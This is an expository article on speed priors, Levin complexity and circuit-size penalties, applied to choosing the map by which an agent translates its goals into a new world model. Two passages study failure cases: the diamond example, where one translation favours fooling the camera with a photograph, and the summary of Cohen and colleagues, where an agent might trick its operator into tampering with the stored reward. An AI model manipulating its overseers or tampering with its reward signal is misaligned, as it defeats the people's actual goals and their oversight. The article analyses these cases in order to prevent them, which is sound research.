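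Suppose a million bits come from a source for which Dₙ is 14, and a predictor that uses the source's true probabilities gets 100,000 of them wrong. The S_Kt predictor then makes at most about 2,400 more errors on average. If the source were deterministic, the predictor using the true probabilities would make no errors, and the S_Kt predictor would make at most 28.

Dₙ stays small because a program can decode x from about −log μ(x) bits in polynomial time. That program's weight in S_Kt is therefore at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n, and the logarithm of that polynomial grows like log n. The time penalty worsens the bounds by only a logarithmic factor compared with Solomonoff's prior.

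The same argument for S_Fast gives μ(x)² in place of μ(x), because S_Fast counts length twice. This adds the entropy of the first n bits to the bound on Dₙ. For fair coin tosses, that entropy grows in proportion to n, so the bound is trivial, because no predictor can lose more than n in n steps.

The problem does not arise for a deterministic sequence, because its true probability is 1, which stays 1 when squared. If a program prints the sequence in polynomial time, a predictor using S_Fast has only logarithmic loss, provided that correct predictions incur no loss. It is not known whether S_Fast predicts random sequences well, and Filan and colleagues suspect that it does not.

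An earlier predictor by Vladimir Vovk runs in polynomial time but succeeds only on distributions that meet two limits fixed in advance, one on computing time and one on how much of a program the computation may read. S_Kt covers every polynomial without limits fixed in advance, much as Kt avoids the time limit in Kᵗ.

Both speed priors also satisfy Schmidhuber's requirement that slow computations have little total weight. For S_Kt, strings that no program prints within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t, because their programs' weights sum to at most 1 before each is divided by a running time of at least t.

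In both priors, too, slow programs eventually become irrelevant. If program p prints the first n bits of a sequence in f(n) steps, and g(n) grows faster than f(n), then the share of the weight due to programs slower than g(n) goes to zero. The proof bounds the ratio of slow to fast weight, in the case of S_Kt, by

2^|p| · f(n)/g(n).

For a 300-bit program, this guarantee applies only once the other programs are 2³⁰⁰ times as slow. The result holds in the limit of long sequences and gives no reason to expect fast programs to dominate at lengths a computer could process.

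### How long the priors take to compute

Dividing by the running time makes the priors computable but still very slow to calculate. Filan and colleagues give these results for approximations within a fixed small relative error:

| Task | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of n bits | at most exponential time | at most doubly exponential time |
| Next bit of a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | polynomial time | at most 2 to the power of a polynomial |
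| Every string in polynomial time | impossible | impossible |

The upper bounds come from running the phases of FAST until little weight remains. After k phases, the missing part of S_Fast is at most 2⁻ᵏ. For S_Kt the bound is the weaker 2/(k + 1), because a great many long programs may finish quickly, and their weights add up. S_Fast gives these programs less weight by counting their length twice.

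For a 20-bit string and a 10% error, ignoring polynomial factors, the bound for S_Fast is about 44 phases and 10¹⁵ steps. The bound for S_Kt is about 21 million phases, the last of which takes more than 2^(21 million) steps. Better algorithms may exist, since the upper and lower bounds are far apart.

No polynomial-time approximation works for all strings. If one did, we could use it to build a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the approximation assigns the lower probability. This sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so by the prediction theorems the approximation would make only logarithmically many errors on it. That contradicts the construction, which makes the approximation wrong on every bit. S_Fast could still be quick to compute on particular polynomial-time sequences, because the time needed depends on which program prints the sequence.

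More recent work replaces the speed priors with a universal distribution that has a fixed time limit. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines it by running a universal machine for t steps on random bits, with an optional extra string as free input. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) notes that its probabilities can be calculated efficiently, roughly speaking, exactly when one-way functions do not exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them.

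Both papers therefore work with samples from the distribution, or from its predictions, instead of exact probabilities. Sampling can also be slow. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, the earlier procedure for sampling a string's continuation takes time exponential in the string's computational depth. Computational depth, a relative of Bennett's logical depth, measures roughly how many bits a time limit adds to the string's description.

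An agent can score two given bridge programs without computing either prior, by counting the bits in each program and timing it. Finding out whether some other program has a lower score is harder, and may take Levin's search about 2^Kt(φ) steps.

### From predicting sequences to choosing a bridge

The guarantees for S_Kt depend on feedback, and observations provide none about which of two equally good bridges is right. A sequence predictor sees the next bit and shifts weight away from programs that got it wrong. But if two programs contain the same new world model and differ only in their bridges, they make the same predictions. Every observation then multiplies their weights by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. An agent using the wrong bridge would satisfy the loss bound just as well as one using the right bridge.

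Constants also matter more when choosing a bridge. The constant in Dₙ depends on μ, and its effect on the average loss per step fades as the sequence grows. With a bridge, there is no growing sequence over which to average the constant, so changing the programming language can still reverse the ranking of the identity and its mirror image.

In a prior over sequences, t(p, x) is the time program p needs to print the whole string x, and p can reuse intermediate results. For a bridge, t(p) is the time p needs for one state, unless we count many evaluations together. The theorems also assume that the true distribution can be estimated in polynomial time. The corresponding assumption for bridges would be that the intended translation is quick to compute, which needs separate evidence.

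The averaging in S_Kt could still carry over. S_Kt averages over all programs, and an agent could similarly average the translated utilities over several bridges, weighting each bridge by 2^(−score). If the identity scored one bit lower than the mirror image, it would get two thirds of the weight. Standing at place d would then be worth 2/3 and standing at place a 1/3, instead of the 1 and 0 that the identity alone gives. Averaging makes the agent less dependent on the best-scoring bridge, but the weights still come entirely from the prior.

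### Encrypted states

The following example shows how much the three measures can disagree. The states of the new model are states of the old one encrypted with a 256-bit key, and the bridge is the map that decrypts each state. Both programs below contain a 300-bit decryption routine that takes 2¹⁰ steps.

The first program doesn't contain the key. It has 100 more bits of code for trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys and recognising the right one, for instance because only that key produces a legal state of the old model. It is 400 bits long and takes 2²⁵⁶ · 2¹⁰ = 2²⁶⁶ steps. The second program stores the key, so it has 300 + 256 = 556 bits and takes 2¹⁰ steps. Leaving out constants, the scores are:

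| Measure | Formula | Search for the key | Stored key | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | length | 400 | 556 | search |
| Kt | length + log t | 400 + 266 = 666 | 556 + 10 = 566 | stored key |
| S_Fast | 2 × length + log t | 800 + 266 = 1,066 | 1,112 + 10 = 1,122 | search |

The S_Fast score is minus the logarithm of a program's weight, so a lower score again means a higher weight. S_Kt gives each program a weight matching its Kt score, so it ranks the stored key first.

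The search program would take about 10⁵⁴ years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, while the stored-key program finishes in 1,024 steps. S_Fast still gives the search program 2⁵⁶ times as much weight, because storing the key adds 312 bits to the score by lengthening the program and subtracts only 256 by shortening its running time.

The length of the key doesn't affect the difference in Kt between storing the key and searching for it. If the key has k bits, storing it adds k bits to the program, while searching for it multiplies the running time by 2ᵏ, which also adds k bits to the score. The totals are 310 + k for the stored key and 410 + k for the search, so the difference is always the 100 bits of code for the search loop. This is because Levin's search finds a program by trying strings of bits, and moving part of that blind search inside the program doesn't reduce the computation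 it takes.

The other two measures depend on the length of the key:

| Measure | Search for a k-bit key | Stored k-bit key | When the search scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 400 | 300 + k | k above 100 |
| Kt | 410 + k | 310 + k | never |
| S_Fast | 810 + k | 610 + 2k | k above 200 |

With a 128-bit key, for example, K favours the search, while S_Fast favours the stored key. On Baez and Stay's continuum, the preference in the 256-bit example switches at b/a = 156/256, or about 0.61, which is between the ratios for S_Fast (½) and Kt (1).

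If the search program could save the key after finding it, it would need to search only once. Suppose an agent evaluates N states and counts the total time. The search program then takes 2²⁶⁶ + N · 2¹⁰ steps, and the stored-key program takes N · 2¹⁰. Their Kt scores become equal when N reaches about 2¹⁰⁰, which is more states than any agent is likely to evaluate. At that point the search program takes about 2¹⁵⁶ times as long, which adds 156 bits to its score and cancels its 156-bit advantage in length.

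Both programs compute the same map, so choosing between them doesn't change the translated utilities. The time penalty would change what an agent wants only if it reversed the order of two different bridges.

### How much a logarithmic charge can change

A machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 40,000 years to run 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so log t is below about 100 for any bridge an agent could run in practice. If one such bridge is more than 100 bits shorter than another, it has the lower Kt score however much slower it is. For S_Fast, which counts each doubling of time as half a bit of length, the corresponding threshold is 50 bits.

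In most uses the limit would be tighter. If an evaluation may take at most one second on the same machine, log t is at most 60. A bridge that takes a full second per state then has a time penalty only about 50 bits larger than one that takes a thousand steps, though the agent could evaluate 10¹⁵ states with the faster bridge in the time the slower one takes to evaluate one.

Differences of this size matter when two bridges have nearly the same length. They can offset a 40-bit exception but not a 6,600-bit table. Changing the programming language could shift the difference in length between two bridges by up to 400 bits if the interpreter is 200 bits long, which is four times the largest possible effect of running time.

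Kt also does not exclude bridges that are impossible to run. A bridge that takes 2²⁶⁶ steps has only 266 bits added to its score for time, so it still scores lower than a fast bridge that is 300 bits longer. Excluding it would require a hard time limit or a penalty proportional to the number of steps.

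## What changes when the penalty is the size of a circuit?

A penalty on circuit size grows a little faster than the number of steps, so it can exclude bridges that would take too long to run. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from one or two others. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its one input. Wires carry bits from the circuit's inputs through the gates to its outputs and never form a loop. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

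The diamond-making machine, for example, has to recognise nuclei with six protons. If its new model stores the number of protons as four bits, b₃b₂b₁b₀, six is 0110. An AND gate checks that b₂ and b₁ are both 1. An OR gate followed by a NOT gate checks that b₃ and b₀ are both 0. A final AND gate combines the two results. The circuit has size 4, and the path through the OR, the NOT and the last AND gives it depth 3. A bridge that also required six neutrons would need 8 gates, so a size penalty favours the smaller circuit, which ignores neutrons and therefore counts carbon-14 as carbon.

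These sizes depend on which gates we allow and count. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2025), in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, use one measure that counts every gate and another that leaves out NOT gates. If we label the four places in the mirrored corridor 00, 01, 10 and 11, the identity bridge needs no gates and the mirror-image bridge needs two NOT gates. Both bridges therefore have size zero if we don't count NOT gates.

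The choice of gates can also reverse a ranking. Suppose bridge A depends on whether an odd number of 101 particular bits are 1, and bridge B on whether 201 particular bits are all 1. With AND and OR gates and free NOT gates, A takes 300 gates, by a formula that Carmosino and colleagues quote, and B takes 200. If we add a gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, A takes only 100 gates, while B still takes 200. Changing the gates can therefore multiply a circuit's size, whereas changing the programming language adds at most a fixed number of bits to a description length.

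### From programs to circuits

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs and no loops. A program can contain the six-proton test once and apply it to a list of any length, but a circuit for a million nuclei needs a million copies of the test, which take 4 million gates in total. A world with one more nucleus needs a different circuit.

Any program with a known time limit can be turned into a circuit for inputs of a given length. *Simple circuit simulations of classical and quantum Turing machines* (2021) describes an easy way to do this for a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape divided into cells. The circuit for t steps is laid out like a brick wall, with 2t rows of t + 1 bricks. Each brick is a gate that updates two neighbouring cells. The circuit has about 2t² gates because it updates every cell the machine might reach, although the machine works on only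 one cell at a time.

The standard conversion, which Pippenger and Fischer published in 1979, needs only on the order of t log t gates. It rewrites the machine so that its position on the tape at each step depends only on the length of the input. According to *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025), the rewritten machine takes on the order of t log t steps, and its position at any step is quick to calculate. Since we know in advance which cells each step uses, each step needs only a small group of gates. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) notes that a computer can also construct the circuit in time polynomial in the number of steps.

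For the bridge that predicts whether a simulated material ends up solid or liquid, this conversion gives about 30 billion gates for the full simulation and 1.7 million for the shortcut rules, ignoring constant factors and assuming the steps are those of a tape machine. A circuit for the lookup table can be built directly. A selector uses one bit of the state to choose between two smaller tables, which takes three gates plus a NOT gate shared by all the selectors for that bit. Splitting on 17 of the 20 bits takes 131,071 selectors and leaves functions of the other three bits. Only 256 such functions exist, so each can be built once and shared. The total is under 400,000 gates.

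| Method | Program length, in bits | Kt score | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup table | about 1,049,000 | about 1,049,000 | under 400,000 |
| shortcut rules | 5,000 | 5,017 | about 1,700,000 |
| full simulation | 300 | 330 | about 30,000,000,000 |

The simulation has by far the lowest Levin complexity, but the table gives the smallest of the three circuits. A circuit designed specifically for the shortcut rules might be smaller still. Each extra bit in the state roughly doubles the size of the table, so at about 40 bits the table becomes larger than the circuit for a simulation that still takes a billion steps.

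In the example of encrypted states, the program that tries every key would become a circuit of about 2²⁷⁴ gates. The program that stores the key would become a circuit of about 10,000 gates, because the key's bits are constants and need no gates. Both circuits compute the same bridge, so the bridge's circuit size is at most about 10,000 gates, and having a shorter program doesn't change that.

### Whether circuit size gives a probability distribution

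AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that circuit size has an advantage over Turing-machine time. Time alone can't give a probability distribution, so one has to add a simplicity term and decide how much to weight it. Circuit size, he says, gives a distribution by itself because the number of gates is already a kind of description length.

A prior over Turing machines can't depend on running time alone. Infinitely many machines finish within ten steps, since one can keep adding rules that a machine never uses. If machines with equal running times get equal weights, the weights can't add up to 1.

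For circuits, the answer depends on how much each gate adds to the penalty. In a circuit with n inputs and s gates, each gate has one of three types and takes its inputs from among n + s places, so there are at most

(3(n + s)²)ˢ

circuits. Numbering the gates differently doesn't change the circuit, and allowing for this leaves about 2^(s log s) circuits once s is larger than n, up to constants in the exponent. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, uses the matching fact that a circuit of size s can be written down in on the order of s log s bits.

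Suppose the penalty is one bit per gate, so that a circuit of size s gets weight 2⁻ˢ. There are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits with 1,000 gates, each with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so their total weight is about 2⁹⁰⁰⁰. The totals for larger sizes are even greater, and the sum over all sizes is infinite. With a penalty of 20 bits per gate, the same problem arises at about a million gates. A penalty of 2 log(n + s) + 3 bits per gate makes the sum finite, because the total weight of the circuits of size s is then at most (3/8)ˢ, and these totals add up to at most 0.6 for circuits with at least one gate.

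Hubinger's claim holds if the penalty per gate grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size, which makes the total penalty roughly the length of a complete wiring list. One bit per gate, the penalty in the later "circuit distillation prior", is too small for the claim to hold.

A wiring list can also be much longer than the shortest description of a circuit. Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, shows that a version of the standard conversion produces very regular circuits. Each gate's name is a short type and an address (33 bits for a billion steps), and a small program can compute from the name which gates feed into that gate. A 300-bit simulation converted into a circuit of 30 billion gates therefore still has a short description, but a size penalty counts every gate.

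With a fixed input length, we can avoid the infinite sum by weighting functions instead of circuits, with each function's weight set by its smallest circuit. There are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions from 20 bits to one bit, so any positive weights have a finite sum. But if each gate halves the weight, almost all the probability still goes to functions with no pattern that a small circuit could use. Each function has a circuit of fewer than 400,000 gates, so the total weight is above 2⁶⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰. Fewer than 2²⁸²⁰⁰⁰ functions have circuits of 10,000 gates or less, so their combined probability is below 2⁻³⁶⁶⁰⁰⁰.

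This matters to an agent that averages translated utilities over many bridges. Before the agent has any evidence, its average would come almost entirely from bridges that resemble random tables. An agent that takes only the bridge with the smallest circuit is unaffected, because dividing all the weights by the same total leaves their order unchanged.

The same count shows how large a typical table must be. Claude Shannon used it in 1949 to prove that almost every function of n bits needs on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates, which is about 52,000 for 20 bits. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) sharpens this result by showing, roughly speaking, that for α between 0 and 1, 2^(α·2ⁿ) of the 2^(2ⁿ) functions have circuits of at most α · 2ⁿ/n gates.

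### Size, depth and memorising

Size measures the total work a circuit does, while depth measures how long it takes if all its gates can operate in parallel. A lookup table is large but shallow. One way to build the 20-bit table is to test for every "solid" state separately and combine the results. The circuit then has one layer of NOT gates, five layers of AND gates and at most 20 layers of OR gates, so its depth is at most 26. The brick wall for the billion-step simulation has 2 billion rows. A depth penalty therefore strongly favours the table, even for states long enough to make the table larger than the simulation's circuit.

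A bridge can also memorise only the states that someone has checked and give a default answer for all others. For 1,000 checked states of 300 bits, this circuit needs a depth of at most 20. *Musings on the Speed Prior* warns that a strong enough penalty on depth or running time leads to such memorising, so Hubinger thinks the prior needs a substantial simplicity component.

A size penalty may not prevent memorising either. A circuit can tell 1,000 different states apart with 999 selectors, without comparing all 300 bits with every stored state. This takes about 3,300 gates, including the NOT gates. If the correct bridge needs more gates than that, the memorising circuit is smaller and still passes every check. At about three gates per checked state, the simulation's 30 billion gates could be the smaller option only after about 10 billion checks. By contrast, a penalty on description length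 favours the 300-bit simulation as soon as the memorised answers take more than 300 bits to store.

Hubinger gives a less extreme example, in which spheres bounce around in a cube and collide only with near neighbours during training. The simplest program has one rule for collisions between any two spheres, while a fast program skips the distant pairs and so fails once the spheres have mixed. If each of 100 spheres has six neighbours, only 300 of the 4,950 pairs are neighbours, so a circuit that tests only neighbours needs about a sixteenth as many copies of the collision test as one that tests every pair. Hubinger adds that a size penalty should still give a circuit that handles new positions within each region, and that training data with enough mixing would teach it the rest.

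In the comments, one reader disputes that a depth penalty always leads to a table. A table with N entries has a depth of about log N, while a function that only reads the last bit of its input has constant depth, so a depth penalty favors the function. Hubinger answers that realistic tasks are unlikely to have circuits as shallow as log N. For the 20-bit bridge, a depth penalty favors a rule over the table only if the rule needs fewer than 26 layers.

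The reader proposes charging for wires as well. In this version, gates and wires take up space, wires can't overlap, and a signal takes time proportional to the length of its wire. The number of entries within reach in time t grows like t³, so looking up one of N entries takes about N^(1/3). If the gates also have to get rid of their heat, the number grows like t², and the lookup takes about N^(1/2). Leaving out constant factors except in the depths, the penalties for a table are:

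| Penalty on | Table for 20-bit states | Table for 60-bit states |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 26 | 67 |
| Time with wires | about 100 | about 1,000,000 |
| Time with wires and a heat limit | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000,000 |
| Size | about 52,000 | about 2 × 10¹⁶ |

When the model of computation includes wires and a heat limit, a 60-bit table takes about as long as a billion-step simulation, and longer tables take more time. Hubinger asked whether this was just a penalty on circuit size. The reader replied that a size penalty favors one tangled circuit of N − 1 gates over two separate circuits of N/2 gates each, while a wire penalty tends to favor the separate circuits because their wires are shorter. The reader expects a wire penalty to produce circuits that divide problems into sensible parts, but calls this an untested intuition. The proposal also ignores constant factors, which the reader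 admits is a bad idea, since some algorithms are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

### Finding the smallest circuit

Counting a circuit's gates is easy, but showing that no smaller circuit computes the same bridge is much harder. By the formula above, even ten gates on 20 inputs can be arranged in up to 2¹¹⁴ ways. The minimum circuit size problem is to decide, given a function's full table and a number s, whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the function. It is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, because one can run a proposed circuit on every entry in the table.

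Nobody knows whether the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Hirahara repeats a report that Levin delayed publishing his original work on such problems because he hoped to include a proof that this one is NP-hard. According to Jackman's *XOR-SE in PTIME* (2026), if the problem has a fast algorithm, then one-way functions do not exist. If it is NP-hard, then some problems that can be solved in exponential time have no fast randomised algorithm that is always right. Nobody has yet proved that such problems exist.

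Ilango's *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* offers what he considers the strongest evidence yet for hardness, using a version of the problem in which circuits can consult a shared random function. The difficulty may also depend on s. *Simple general magnification of circuit lower bounds* (2025) explains that when s is very small compared with the table, too few tables have a circuit of that size for the problem to be NP-hard, unless a widely believed conjecture about complexity classes is false. An agent would still have to search for small circuits, because this result doesn't provide a method for finding them.

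An agent usually knows the correct old state for only some of the new ones, so its table is only partly filled. Hirahara proved that finding the size of the smallest circuit that matches the known entries of such a table is NP-hard under randomised reductions, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. Even approximating that size within a factor that grows slowly with the size of the table is NP-hard. The same holds for the length of the shortest program that runs within a time limit, and for KT, which adds a program's length to its running time instead of to the logarithm of that time. The solid-or-liquid bridge has a KT of about 105,000 with the shortcut rules, 1,049,000 with the table and a billion with the simulation.

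In *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) proved a stronger result for circuits without NOT gates. They showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest such circuit that fits a list of labelled examples, even within a factor close to the length of the list. Their proof assumes a randomised form of the exponential time hypothesis, according to which 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve.

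That assumption may be false. In October 2026, The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis by one of their models. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the proof checker Lean verified a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's result that would still refute the hypothesis, and an independent review is under way. Majumdar already treats the hypothesis as refuted. If either disproof holds, Cavalar and colleagues' result loses its support, but Hirahara's does not depend on the hypothesis.

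Under different assumptions, one about cryptography and one about the length of logical proofs, Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) show that learning functions with small circuits from examples is NP-hard, even if the learner may express its answer in some other form. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* describes a connection in the other direction, in which an algorithm that only distinguishes structured tables from random ones can often be used to build a learning algorithm.

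In practice, an agent would compare the smallest circuits it has found for two bridges. Each gives only an upper limit on the bridge's true circuit size, so further search could reverse the ranking and change which translated utility function the agent adopts.

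## When does counting time change which translation wins?

Penalizing computation changes what an agent wants only if it changes which map wins and the agent can reach states where the two maps disagree. A hypothetical example with made-up numbers shows when this happens under each penalty described so far.

An agent's goal is for a diamond to be in a room. Its old model has two states, "in the room" with utility 1 and "elsewhere" with utility 0. Its new model describes the room in much more detail, including the wiring of a camera and other sensors. The agent has records of 10,000 past states, each with the diamond's true location, and three bridges between the models give the correct location in every record.

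Bridge P computes the sensor readings and infers from them whether the diamond is there. Its program has 1,200 bits and takes 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, because it evaluates many possible explanations of the readings. Bridge D finds the diamond itself in the new model. Its program has 2,000 bits, since it must specify how the new model represents a diamond, but it takes only 2¹² = 4,096 steps. Bridge Q checks whether the door is locked. This gives the right answer for 99% of the records, and Q stores the other 100 as exceptions, at 30 bits each. Its program has 600 bits for the check and 3,000 for the list, and it takes 2⁸ = 256 steps.

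A thief may come tonight, and the agent has three plans. It can post a guard, who needs the door unlocked. It can leave the door unlocked and hang a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. Or it can lock the door, although the thief could still use the skylight. The expected translated utilities are:

| Plan | P | D | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post a guard | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hang the photograph | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 |
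| Lock the door | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |

Each bridge leads to a different plan. If D is the intended translation, an agent that uses P keeps the diamond in the room with probability 0.50, when another plan would have kept it there with probability 0.90. The records don't help to choose between P and D, because none of them includes sensor tampering.

Without the photograph, P and D give the same utilities, and the agent posts a guard under either. More generally, suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and two bridges disagree only on states with a total probability of at most ε under every plan. Switching bridges then changes each plan's expected utility by at most ε, so a plan that leads all others by more than 2ε stays best. Under D, the guard leads the locked door by 0.30. If those were the only plans, P could be wrong in almost 15% of cases without changing the agent's choice.

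### Scoring the three bridges

To compute the scores below, we assume that these are the best programs for the three maps. A linear time penalty adds λ bits to a program's score for each step, so one step counts as much as λ bits of program length.

| Measure | P | D | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1,200 | 2,000 | 3,600 | P |
| Kt | 1,230 | 2,012 | 3,608 | P |
| S_Fast | 2,430 | 4,012 | 7,208 | P |
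| Linear, λ = 10⁻⁸ | 1,211 | 2,000 | 3,600 | P |
| Linear, λ = 0.001 | about 1,075,000 | 2,004 | 3,600 | D |
| Linear, λ = 1 | about 1.07 billion | 6,096 | 3,856 | Q |
| Circuit size, in gates | about 32 billion | about 50,000 | about 5,000 | Q |

P takes 2¹⁸ times as long as D, which adds only 18 bits to P's Kt score, while D's program is 800 bits longer. D would win under Kt only if it were less than 18 bits longer than P, and under S_Fast only if it were less than 9 bits longer. At their actual lengths, D would win under Kt only if P took more than 2⁸¹² steps, and the longest bridge an agent could run in practice takes about 2¹⁰⁰.

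The gate counts for P and D use the t log t estimate for converting a program into a circuit. For Q, the same estimate gives about 2,000 gates, and comparing the state with 100 stored exceptions of 30 bits takes about 3,000 more. These counts are upper limits, and a circuit designed by hand for D could be much smaller. If it had fewer than 5,000 gates, D might beat Q.

A linear time penalty with λ = 1 gives the measure KT. In *Power from Random Strings*, Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005) define it for a string whose bits a program computes one at a time, given each bit's position. This suits a bridge, because we can treat the state as the position and the old model's answer as the bit. They prove that KT and circuit size are polynomially related, so neither can be small while the other is enormous. Kt is roughly the size of a circuit that also has gates for solving a problem as hard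 as any solvable in exponential time. Such gates could let a small circuit carry out a long inference like P's, which helps explain why Kt hardly penalises P.

### The threshold

Take a short, slow program with length L_S and running time t_S, and a longer, faster one with length L_F and running time t_F. The faster program wins if

L_F + λ · t_F < L_S + λ · t_S,

which is the same as

λ > (L_F − L_S) / (t_S − t_F).

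The threshold is therefore the difference in length divided by the difference in time. For P and D it is 800 / (2³⁰ − 2¹²), or about 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ bits per step. For D and Q it is 1,600 / (2¹² − 2⁸), or about 0.42 bits per step. P wins when λ is below the lower threshold, D wins when it is between the two, and Q wins when it is above the higher one. The upper end of D's range is about 560,000 times the lower end, so we would only need to know roughly where the range is to choose a λ that selects D.

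If we replace λt with any other increasing function g(t), the faster program wins when g(t_S) − g(t_F) is greater than L_F − L_S. So a time penalty changes the agent's plan only if the shorter program is the slower one, its extra time adds more to its score than its shorter length saves, and the two maps disagree enough about states the agent could bring about. The new winner must also beat every other bridge, so a penalty strong enough to defeat P is not sufficient if it also lets Q defeat D.

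A bridge of medium length and speed may not win at any exchange rate. If D had 2,500 bits and took 2²⁹ steps, it would beat P only for λ above 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and Q only for λ below 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. A hard limit of 2²⁹ steps would still select D, because P would exceed the limit and Q is longer than D.

The running times above exclude the new model's computation before any bridge starts. Suppose this computation takes 2³² steps and we add them to every bridge's running time. The linear thresholds stay the same, because they depend only on differences in time. But in Kt the extra steps go inside the logarithm, and the difference between the time terms of P and D falls from 18 bits to about 0.3.

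The thresholds also depend on having the best program for each map. Suppose someone finds a faster program for P's map that is 1,700 bits long and takes 2¹⁶ steps. D then wins only for λ above 0.0049, about 6,500 times the old threshold. At λ = 0.001, the faster program would make the agent switch from posting a guard to hanging the photograph, without any new evidence about the diamond.

No penalty for computation can distinguish between mirror-image bridges of equal length and speed. Their scores are L + g(t) with the same L and t, so they tie for every λ and every function g.

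### More records

Q's score depends on how many records the agent has, because each new exception makes its list longer. If the cue still fails for 1% of records, 100,000 records give 1,000 exceptions and a program of 30,600 bits. Finding a state in the sorted list takes a few more comparisons, about 350 steps in total. D now beats Q for every λ below about 7.6, up from 0.42. The threshold between P and D stays at 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ because neither program has grown. With λ = 1, D overtakes Q at about 17,000 records. By the rough estimate for circuits, it does so at about 150,000.

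D can't win when there are few records. At 4,600 records, Q stores 46 exceptions in a 1,980-bit program, which is shorter and faster than D's. Below 2,000 records, Q's program is also shorter than P's, so Q wins under every measure in the table.

P could also lose when time isn't counted, given enough records in which someone had tampered with a sensor, P gave the wrong answer and a person knew the right one. Each such record would add a 30-bit exception to P. After 27 of them, P would be longer than D, and D would win on K alone. The right answers are hard to get, since the people keeping the records may themselves depend on the sensors.

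### A published case with a charge for memory

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) study a closely related choice in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. Their agent works in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its rewards. The agent tries to maximise its reward only for the current episode, which ends before the operator can leave the room. So nothing it causes outside the room can affect that episode's rewards, as long as the reward is what the operator types in.

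But another world model, in which the reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, fits the same history if nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that adopts this model might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number. Cohen and colleagues want the agent to settle on a "benign" model, roughly one in which events the agent causes outside the room don't affect the current episode's reward.

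They penalize memory use instead of time. A world model's prior weight includes the factor β^space, where β is between 0 and 1 and space is mainly the memory the model uses during an episode. On a log scale, this is a penalty of log(1/β) bits per memory cell, which is one bit when β = ½ and ten bits when β = 1/1,024. Their theorem is that, as β goes to zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models goes to one.

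The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. Intuitively, a model has to keep track of the outside world during the episode if events there can change the reward. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues compared ten simulated environments from a public leaderboard for learning agents. For each environment, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. Its widest layer had 20 units or fewer for the two environments with the smallest states, and 400 and 1,600 units for the two with the largest.

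This supports a general link between the size of an environment and the memory needed to model it, but the environments also differ in difficulty. The last two have states of the same size, yet one needed a layer four times as wide. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter, and they suggest that a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

Cohen and colleagues can make their penalty as strong as they like, whereas an extreme time penalty in the diamond example selects Q. The difference arises because they take the limit of unlimited experience for each β before making β smaller. By then, observations have ruled out crude models that use little memory. Q survives in the diamond example because the record there is finite. If the record keeps growing, a λ high enough to defeat P will eventually be low enough for D to defeat Q, unless another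 short, fast bridge also fits the whole record. Cohen and colleagues exclude such models with their assumption about memory, and a time penalty for bridges would need a similar assumption about speed.

### Changing the machine

A change of machine can turn a running time of t steps into about t log t, or even t². If the programs' lengths stay the same and we ignore constant factors, D wins in these ranges:

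| Running time on the new machine | Lowest λ for D | Highest λ for D |
|---|---|---|
| t | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.42 |
| t log t | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.034 |
| t² | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

Squaring the running times lowers one end of the range by a factor of about a billion and the other by about 4,000. With λ = 0.1, the agent chooses D on the original machine and Q on the other two. With λ = 10⁻⁵, it chooses D on all three.

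Kt changes much less. Squaring t only doubles log t, so the scores become 1,260, 2,024 and 3,616, and their order stays the same. The prediction guarantees for the speed prior S_Kt tolerate similar changes, because Filan and colleagues assume only that their universal machine runs other machines' programs with a polynomial slowdown, which the logarithm reduces to a constant factor.

The change in the programs' lengths can affect Kt more than its whole time term does. With a 200-bit interpreter, the 800-bit gap between P and D could become anything from 400 to 1,200 bits, while the time term differs by only 18 bits. Under a linear charge for time, the same change moves the threshold between P and D by at most half, much less than squaring the running times does. But if the interpreter takes more than 400 bits, D could become the shorter program and win without any charge for time.

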